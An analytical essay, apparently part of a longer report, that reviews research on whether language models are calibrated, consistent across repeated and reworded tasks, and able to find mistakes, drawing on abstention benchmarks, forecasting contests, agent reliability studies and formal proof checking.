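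The traits probably go together partly because of a shared ability. Intelligent people tend to do better on exams and somewhat better on tests of judgement. Mellers and colleagues report a correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and accuracy in the forecasting tournaments, and correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and various tests of rational thinking. If shared ability were the main reason, we might expect a model with the same general ability to have the traits too.

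But these correlations are small, and much of the other evidence points to training. If general ability produced good calibration, the highly educated political experts should have had it. Weather forecasters become well calibrated by making thousands of forecasts and finding out each time whether they were right, and this calibration extends only partly to their forecasts of hail. Chess masters are no better than anyone else at detecting fraud, and Larrick and Feiler describe the failure of expertise to carry over from one field to another as one of the main findings of this research.

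Practical skills probably go with exam marks for the same reason. People who pass a medical licensing exam can usually examine a patient too, mainly because medical school taught them to do both.

Selection can also make the traits go together. Suppose that medical schools expelled every student who was careless with patients, whatever their marks. Nearly all doctors with high marks would then be careful, as premise 1 requires, but so would nearly all doctors with low marks. A patient could safely infer from a doctor's licence that the doctor was careful, and the doctor's marks would add no further evidence of care. A model that gets the same marks has not been through this selection.

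## Does accuracy bring calibrated confidence?

Weather forecasters become well calibrated through daily feedback. Language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text, so they may score well on exams without being well calibrated. A doctor who is unsure of a dose can look it up, but only if she notices that she is unsure, and a hospital would want a model to detect its own uncertainty too. The relevant tests use questions that have an answer, whether or not the model can give it.

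### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways, which can give different results. The simplest is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. They can also look at the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back.

Before a model writes a token, it gives a probability to every possible token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of "B" is a natural measure of the model's confidence in B. In free text, "Paris" and "the French capital" split the probability even though they mean the same thing. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that later training often skews token probabilities. Many companies also keep these probabilities secret.

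Agreement among a model's repeated answers is not a reliable sign that they are correct when the model has learned something false. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle may give that date twenty times out of twenty.

Any model can give a percentage, but its behavior may not match it. Hu and colleagues describe models that can repeat that a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, but don't produce heads at that rate when they simulate the tosses.

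*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's token probabilities with its stated confidence on four-option questions about obscure facts. The token probabilities were poorly calibrated because they were far too high. To make them match GPT-4o's accuracy, the researchers had to divide the raw scores behind them by 4.1, which turns 99% into about 75% in a choice between two options. But the token probabilities discriminated well, since a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one about 90% of the time. Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

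### Why guessing pays

Suppose an exam asks for a stranger's birthday. A random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this incentive helps explain why models keep hallucinating, or stating falsehoods with confidence.

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and the chance of being right is p, then

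expected score = p − (1 − p)k

Declining earns zero, so answering pays only if p is greater than k / (1 + k).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | Expected score with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the break-even confidence t in their instructions and to deduct t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked every answer right or wrong, and only one could give any credit for "I don't know". Human exams are often marked the same way, but people also learn outside school that bluffing has consequences.

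OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but if each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. Even GPT-5-thinking-mini would have scored higher by declining every question, because fewer than half of its answers were right.

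The argument's arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. The argument also concerns whether a model should answer, which is separate from how confident it should sound. A model could guess at every birthday and honestly add that it was probably wrong. Simple marking gives it no reason to add this, since a hesitant right answer gets the same mark as a confident one. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, makes calibration worse when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

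### Stated confidence on a private test

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested stated confidence directly in *Confidence Bench*, using 200 four-option questions that they wrote and kept private. A quarter were spatial puzzles and a quarter were exact calculations. Others asked for a word at a particular place in a well-known book, or for a fact almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models each took the test three times, stating their confidence in each answer as a percentage.

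Someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, where lower is better. Five of the fifteen models did worse, but a worse Brier score doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration. A system with accuracy a that always states a as its confidence has a Brier score of a(1 − a). If it is right half the time, it scores 0.25, which is worse than the random guesser, even though it is equally well calibrated and much more useful.

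A fairer comparison is between each model's score and the score it would have received by stating its own average accuracy as its confidence on every question. The table makes this comparison for the five models below the random baseline and the two with the best Brier scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
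| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than this. Nearly all its stated confidences were either around 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether its answers were right.

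ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration diverge substantially, partly because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But it tied with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, and both models' scores varied from run to run. Across all fifteen models, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.9 between accuracy and Brier score, and about −0.8 between accuracy and calibration error. The more accurate models were usually better calibrated too.

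More accurate models can have smaller calibration errors without being better at identifying which of their answers are doubtful. Suppose every model stated 90% confidence on every question. A model that was right 80% of the time would have a smaller calibration error than one that was right 60% of the time, because 80 is closer to 90.

The comparison with people relies on a single volunteer, who answered the questions with internet access and one minute for each. They got 70.5% right, with a Brier score of 0.105 and a lower calibration error than any of the models tested. One person's results can't establish how experts would do, and those models are no longer the best.

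### What models do when they don't know

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, run by Artificial Analysis, of whether models decline to answer. It has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. Models can't search for the answers and are told that declining is better than being wrong. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per hundred questions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or got partly right.

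In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was lower, at 26%. Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

Greater accuracy didn't bring calibrated confidence. Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* puts Gemini's hallucination rate at 88%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had raised the accuracy record from 65.4% to 67.2%, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, against 63.6% for Fable 5. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the two models had the same index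 score. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the index than its predecessor, although its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

The test became harder in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a score of 67. It must therefore give about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, which is more than half of the 21 that it doesn't get right. This hallucination rate doesn't necessarily show poor self-knowledge in a model this accurate. About 87% of its clearly right or wrong answers are right, so answering most questions is reasonable when a wrong answer loses only one point.

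Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have a hallucination rate of only 4%. Since they rank below Fable 5.2, their accuracy is at most about 66%. They give fewer right answers than Fable 5.2 and far fewer wrong ones. Which behaviour is better depends on the job. If the penalty were nine points per mistake, Fable 5.2 would lose 108 points for its 12 mistakes and end up with −29, unless it answered more cautiously when told of the penalty.

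### Whether models act on their confidence

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate alone doesn't show whether it declines the right ones. Kumaran and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o the same 1,000 questions twice. The first time, it had to choose one of four answers, and it got 63.7% right. The second time, it could also decline to answer. It declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

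GPT-4o mostly declined to answer questions on which its token probability had been low the first time. Token probability predicted whether it would decline far better than the question's difficulty or how easily a search could find relevant information. But the accuracy of the answers it gave rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, even though it declined over half the questions. If it had answered only the 43% of questions on which its token probabilities were highest, roughly 90% of its answers could have been right, assuming that confidence follows a bell curve among both right and wrong answers. Its token probabilities evidently contained information about its reliability that it didn't use when choosing what to answer. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they wrongly warned that some questions might have no correct answer.

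Kumaran and colleagues also changed the internal activity of a smaller Google model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured how this activity differed between 25 confident and 25 unconfident answers, then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on other questions. At the strongest settings, Gemma declined to answer 66.5% of the questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

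This is good evidence that some internal signal controls whether the model declines, but weaker evidence that the signal is confidence. The researchers chose the confident and unconfident examples by comparing the probability of the model's best answer with the probability of declining. The difference they added may therefore partly represent a tendency to decline, whatever its cause.

Announcing a penalty can make a model more selective. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on questions about little-known facts. With no special instructions, the model answered 97% of them, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When told to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered only 29% and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

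They then asked the model for its confidence, gave it principles about honesty, and told it that a right answer would score one point, a wrong answer minus one, and declining 0.4. GPT-5 mini now answered 56% of the questions. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong but only 19% of those that would have been right.

With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%, since 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Only 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right, so on average it would have earned more by declining those questions. The model responded to the incentive, but it either did not work out the 70% threshold or did not follow it.

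### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting contests offer the fairest comparison between AI systems and people. The events haven't happened yet, so nobody can have memorised the answers, and the scoring rewards well-judged probabilities. The human competitors also have a record of accurate forecasts, unlike the political experts Tetlock studied.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, teams of professional forecasters and bots built on language models predict the same events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four professionals still ranked above every bot in summer 2026.

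AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the standings for 20 August, a bot was first and a person second, according to de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*. When that contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, AFP reported. Each contest has only about fifty questions, so the exact order depends a good deal on luck.

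A claim of parity on another test, ForecastBench, is weaker. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to relying on this 2024 baseline. It is also unclear how much skill some of the scores reflect, because ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price for certain questions. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it.

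The Metaculus results are strong evidence that an AI system can be as well calibrated as very good human forecasters, since poor calibration would have lowered its score. But contestants build the bots specifically for forecasting, and many still do badly. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, so access to a capable language model evidently isn't enough to match them.

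### Accuracy, size and training

GPT-4's history suggests that training can change a model's calibration without changing its knowledge much. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning. Learning to predict text encourages calibration because the model's penalty is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the text that came next. If a word follows 60% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of 60%. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers does not encourage calibration in this way.

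Size seems to help with calibration, but small models can also be cautious. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same company and generation. OpenAI argues, however, that it can be easier for a small model to detect its limits. A model with no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one with some Māori has to assess each question separately. On the current Omniscience test, the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8%, among the lowest. This may only mean that it declines nearly every question, in which case it would be of little use to a hospital.

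Targeted training can improve a model's choice of which questions to answer, but the improvement may not extend to other kinds of question. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program on 2,000 trivia questions to judge which answers to release from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Compared with a filter based on the model's own judgement of its answers, the program released more answers (31% of questions instead of 20%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% instead of 23%). On a second set of factual questions, it still scored worse than a system that never answered. Training the model itself to decline, on a small budget, gave no clear benefit.

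More accurate models tend to be better calibrated, but neither accuracy nor size guarantees good calibration. How developers train a model also has a large effect, and good calibration on one kind of question may not extend to another. People have the same difficulty, as weather forecasters do with hail. A hospital would have to compare a new model's confidence with its results on the hospital's own kinds of cases, and repeat the check for each new version.

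## Do models perform consistently, and fail where an expert would?

A model can be well calibrated on average and still give different answers to the same question. Clients of a good tax adviser expect the same figure if they send her the same papers twice, or if they write "disposed of a residential property" instead of "sold my flat". They also expect her mistakes to be in the complicated returns, so that they know when to pay for a second opinion. Researchers have tested whether models meet these three expectations by repeating tasks, rewording them, and checking which ones the models get wrong.

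### Repeating the same task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied their reliability measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA tasks they used require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the marking key, so the team used only the other 26.

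Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero where they could, but the results still varied. Tiny rounding differences in a model's arithmetic, which depend on things like how busy the company's servers are, can change a word, and one different word early on can send an agent to a different web page.

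Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result each time, stayed low for all the models. The measure is strict, since an agent that solves a task in four out of five attempts scores only 0.36 for that task. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order, and the cost of an attempt varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

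The slow rise in overall reliability is weaker evidence than it looks, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the score. Another two ninths depend on whether the agent takes the same steps and uses similar amounts of time and money from one run to the next, but a good doctor may well take a patient's history in a different order each time. A further two ninths measure how agents cope with faulty tools and changed data formats, where most were already close to the maximum and had little room to improve.

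The low outcome consistency is better evidence, but it can also mislead. If an agent always fails a task and its successor solves it half the time, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though the successor is better. This may partly explain why the smaller models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their attempts differ more.

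After finishing each task, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration, or how closely their confidence matched their success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well their confidence separated the tasks they got right from the ones they got wrong, did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

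On τ-bench, discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, generally improved but was still poor. For most models, keeping only the most confident answers raised accuracy no more than keeping answers at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

Rabanser and colleagues also compared the 26 clean airline tasks with the full set of 50. The agents looked better calibrated on the clean tasks, as expected, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Their consistency did not reliably improve, so bad marking doesn't explain why it was low.

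The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and with 26 tasks, a single task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps) for each benchmark. Another scaffold might have produced quite different results, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

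### Rewording the request

For the same study, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task. On τ-bench, most of the leading models did almost as well on the reworded tasks, but on GAIA several did much worse. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a customer service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does little harm. On the open web, one can lead to the wrong search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

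The agents coped better with broken tools than with new wording. When the researchers made tools fail a fifth of the time, with error messages or refused logins, most agents recovered. A pharmacist would surely have less trouble with a customer who says "end my prescription" instead of "cancel my prescription" than with a computer that keeps crashing.

The measure of robustness to rewording may understate the problem, because it divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, and after rewording it fails 15 of those but solves 15 others. Its accuracy is still 80%, so it gets a perfect score even though the results of 30 tasks changed. Some of those results might have changed anyway, since agents' results also vary when the wording stays the same.

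Wording can also affect exam scores. In some multiple-choice tests, researchers count the option whose text the model gives the highest probability as its choice, instead of having it write an answer. An option may then win because its phrasing is familiar. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a method that rewords each option in several ways and uses the version to which the model gives the highest probability. With four large open models, this brought scores on English and Spanish versions of the same tests closer together, usually by lowering the higher score and raising the lower one. So part of the apparent difference in knowledge between the two languages was due to phrasing. The study didn't include the leading commercial models, and most exams now have the model write its answer.

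*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five chat models on 120 tasks, using hundreds of thousands of prompt variations in vocabulary, grammar or word forms. It found that some kinds of change could improve a model's performance. These are potential gains, however. Someone who tries many wordings and keeps the best one will usually find some improvement by luck.

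Not every study finds that wording matters. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models which of two things they would deal with first in an emergency, such as an unframed watercolour or a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Across 262 questions, rewording made no statistically reliable difference to how often four models put the living creature first. The researchers discarded any rewording that either of two judges rejected, so their rewordings may have been closer to the originals than those in other studies. The questions also had no correct answer, so the result is little evidence about whether rewording affects accuracy.

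Rewording clearly still affects some models on some tasks. The effect seems to be largest on tasks where a model can go wrong in many ways, as in much professional work. The experiments with altered medical questions are more direct evidence about knowledge exams, but they tested older models.

### Sixteen right answers to an easy question

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind (November 2026), both repeats and rewords questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families of four. The questions in a family differ in wording, objects or layout but require the same reasoning, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI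 the Easiest Questions*. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on whole families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting 97.8% of single answers and 92.4% of families right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the current Omniscience test of specialist knowledge, got 73.7% of families right. The weakest model got 18.6%.

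A drop from single answers to families is inevitable, because one mistake in sixteen answers fails the whole family. If Astra had a 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would complete only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did much better than that because its mistakes were concentrated in a few families. That makes it more like a system that always fails the same questions than one that might fail on any question. The resemblance is only partial, since the five best models solved every family at least once in four attempts. They usually had the necessary ability but did not use it every time.

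These percentages depend on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They wrote a first question for each family and tried it four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and a wrong answer from a leading model would seem absurd. The results therefore show that models can fail on such questions and which models handle them best, but not how often a model fails on easy questions in general.

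Kelly and colleagues also kept a first question in the test only if at least three of the four people who tried it answered correctly. Faisal reports that these people averaged only 90.8%, lower than the five best models' scores on single answers. Some of the people's mistakes were presumably slips of attention.

The volunteers answered each question only once, so their 90.8% can't be compared with the models' scores on whole families. If their mistakes were random, a person with that accuracy would give sixteen right answers in a row only about 21% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because some people are more careful than others and some questions are easier. But this test doesn't show that people are more reliable than Astra, even on questions chosen to be hard for models.

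Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. These figures imply that the models were wrong at least about twice as often on questions with images as on questions without them.

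Misreading images matters more in some professions than in others. Counting the cracks in a wall correctly is a basic part of a surveyor's job, while a lawyer who reviews contracts rarely has to interpret a picture. Because the exams contain only written questions, a model could match experts on them in both fields and still be much less dependable in surveying. But more than a quarter of the wrong answers had other causes. The task families without images include manipulating symbols by a fixed rule and following an instruction to avoid a natural way of answering, and lawyers do need to follow instructions exactly.

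### Jagged competence

A model has jagged competence when it succeeds at hard tasks but fails at tasks that people find easy. The name comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that 758 consultants using a language model did much better on tasks that the model could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it could not. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary between the two kinds of task the "jagged frontier".

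The consultants in that experiment were professionals working on realistic business problems, and using the model made them worse at the task it could not do. They evidently couldn't tell reliably when to stop trusting it. That model is long out of date, but *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the same difficulty more generally. A model may answer one question clearly and correctly but give a plausible, confident, wrong answer to another that looks almost the same, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will answer a particular question correctly.

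Models fail more often on tasks that are harder for humans. GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels, from simple look-ups to problems that require coordinating several tools, and all the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were less accurate on the harder levels. An expert would presumably also be less accurate on those levels.

How hard people find an individual question is a much weaker guide to whether a model will answer it correctly, as the Spanish health exams and the school chemistry test showed. If a hospital's doctors double-checked a model's answers only in the cases they found hardest, they would catch some of its mistakes and miss others.

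It is harder to tell whether this unevenness is shrinking. Specific failures often disappear quickly. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions in May and June 2026 because models at the time got them wrong, and by November the best models were answering at least 96% correctly. But some of this improvement may not be real, because a question needed only one wrong answer in twenty to qualify. The earlier models might also have done well on a second try.

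*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* concludes from the record so far that each generation of models can often do tasks that the previous one couldn't, so researchers should repeat any failed test whenever a new model appears. It also concludes that, at any given time, the same model can beat experts at one task and fail at a similar one. Both conclusions seem right. A list of things that models can't do goes out of date within months, but a hospital has to use the models available today, and each new version may have undiscovered weaknesses.

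Making models bigger may not remove the unevenness. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists earlier studies in which larger models did worse on certain benchmarks or extra reasoning lowered accuracy. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Training improves some abilities more than others, and if developers enlarge a model without changing what its training rewards, the neglected abilities may stay behind. On this account, developers could close the gaps by training those abilities directly. This is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements to support it. The explanation would fit the results on Humanity's First Exam if developers had put less effort into counting objects in pictures than into mathematics and programming.

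### Human experts also vary

People are inconsistent too, sometimes by a large margin. In the Swedish experiment that Mellers and colleagues describe, a family doctor's two estimates of the probability of heart failure in the same case differed by more than ten percentage points over a third of the time. If a clinic referred every patient whose estimated probability was above 30%, a doctor who estimated 25% and later 40% from the same notes would send the patient home the first time and to a specialist the second.

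Perfect consistency is therefore too high a standard for calling a model an expert. But the Swedish result doesn't show that models are as consistent as doctors. The doctors gave probabilities, which can move by ten points without being a mistake, whereas Rabanser and colleagues recorded whether an agent completed a task. The doctors may also have remembered some of the cases, which would have made them look more consistent than they were. A fair comparison would have experts and models repeat the same tasks under the same scoring.

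Random mistakes are also easier to catch in a model than in a person. A hospital can ask a model the same question five times in a minute and send the case to a doctor if the answers differ, but it can't ask a busy cardiologist to assess each patient five times. Repeated mistakes are more dangerous in a model, because one model may handle every patient in the hospital. If it misreads a certain kind of chart, it may do so for every patient with that kind of chart, while a doctor with the same weakness affects only her own patients and has colleagues who may notice.

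Human competence is uneven too. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail. But hail is hard for forecasters in general, so an airline can learn to treat any hail forecast with caution. A model may misread the colours on a neon sign, a task people find easy, so they have no similar reason to doubt its answer.

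## Can models find mistakes, including their own?

A hospital can tolerate an unexpected failure if somebody notices it before it harms a patient. Having the model check its own work would be inexpensive, but a model can be good at answering questions and bad at finding mistakes.

Checking is sometimes much easier than answering. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but checking 83 × 97 takes about a minute. At other times checking fails because it repeats the original mistake. If a nurse mistakes a child's weight in pounds for kilograms, she will calculate more than twice the correct dose, and redoing the multiplication will give her the same wrong answer. She could catch the mistake by weighing the child again, because the scales don't depend on her first reading.

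A check is therefore most useful when it is at least partly independent of the reasoning that produced the error. If two pharmacists each independently miss 30% of errors, only 9% get past both. If the second follows the first one's reasoning, 30% still get through.

A model that checks someone else's work already has some of this independence. When it checks its own work, it may get outside feedback, such as a failed software test or an error message from a proof checker. Without feedback, it has to find the mistake using only the abilities that produced it.

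### Mistakes in other people's papers

A checker's false alarms matter as well as the errors it catches, because a checker that flags every step will catch every error. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and ten of them are wrong. A checker that catches nine of the ten but also flags 5% of the correct steps will flag about 59 steps, and only 15% of those will be wrong. Researchers call the share of errors caught recall (90% here) and the share of flagged steps that are wrong precision (15%).

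SPOT, a benchmark introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), tests models on 83 scientific papers with 91 known errors, all confirmed by the papers' authors or by retraction notices. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so about one in sixteen of its objections matched a known error. The true precision may be higher, because models get no credit for finding real errors that nobody has listed.

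A year later, models were doing much better on at least part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) uses 26 of its mathematics and computer science papers, which contain 29 errors in equations or proofs. A single call to a model caught more than half of the errors. The paper compares this with the earlier 21.1%, but that score covers all of SPOT, including duplicated images and other errors that require looking at figures. Some of the retraction notices may also have been in the newer models' training data. Another model graded the reports by whether they contained the known error, which favors reports that list many possible errors.

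Human reviewers miss most errors too. Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who reviewed it noticed an average of two. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 of the journal's reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

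Reviewers found roughly 25% to 33% of the planted errors, while a recent model found over half of the errors in the SPOT selection. These results don't establish that models are better reviewers. The planted errors were mostly faults in the design and reporting of medical studies, which may be easier or harder to spot than a false step in a proof. The reviewers were also judging whether a paper deserved publication, and nobody had told them to look for errors. But the experiments show that a model can miss many mistakes and still be no worse than human reviewers.

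What counts as a mistake also depends on the standard. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two standards for judging proofs. In an olympiad solution, leaving out a difficult argument is a substantial error. In an expert-level proof, the same gap is minor if the author states the missing claim and gives a plausible route to it. Objecting to the gap would therefore identify a substantial error in an olympiad solution, but would be close to a false alarm in an expert-level proof that meets those conditions.

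### Feedback from a proof checker

Mathematicians can remove most of this ambiguity by translating a proof into the language of the proof checker Lean, which reports any line that doesn't follow. A model can then change the line and try again, as often as necessary. Because Lean finds the mistakes, the model only has to repair them.

Models have become very good at finding mistakes, including their own. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version of the result.

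The same method can expose gaps in human proofs. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein announced that mathematicians had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. But the part of the proof about quasithin groups was incomplete, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004. Lean would not have accepted the incomplete proof, because it checks every step. AI agents are now making such checks practical for long proofs. *From Solvers to Research* reports that Anthropic's Claude agents produced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with occasional direction from people.

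Without a complete formal check, AI proofs can contain ordinary mistakes. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, grouped into 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* traces all three withdrawals to one wrong sign in a construction that the papers shared. The three papers were therefore not independent evidence that the construction worked, though they would have looked like separate results to a reader. Four days is a short time to read hundreds of papers, so readers may have found more errors since.

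Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. If the translation of a problem accidentally assumes something impossible, such as a whole number between 2 and 3, anything follows from it, and Lean will accept a worthless proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. A program can likewise pass every software test and still do the wrong thing if the tests left something out.

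### Rereading without feedback

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their reasoning without help. They had GPT-4 answer 200 school mathematics problems, review its answers for mistakes, and then answer again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two, so it must have replaced at least 13 right answers with wrong ones. When the researchers used the answer key to have GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers, its accuracy rose to 97.5%, so it could fix some of its mistakes but needed help to tell which answers were wrong.

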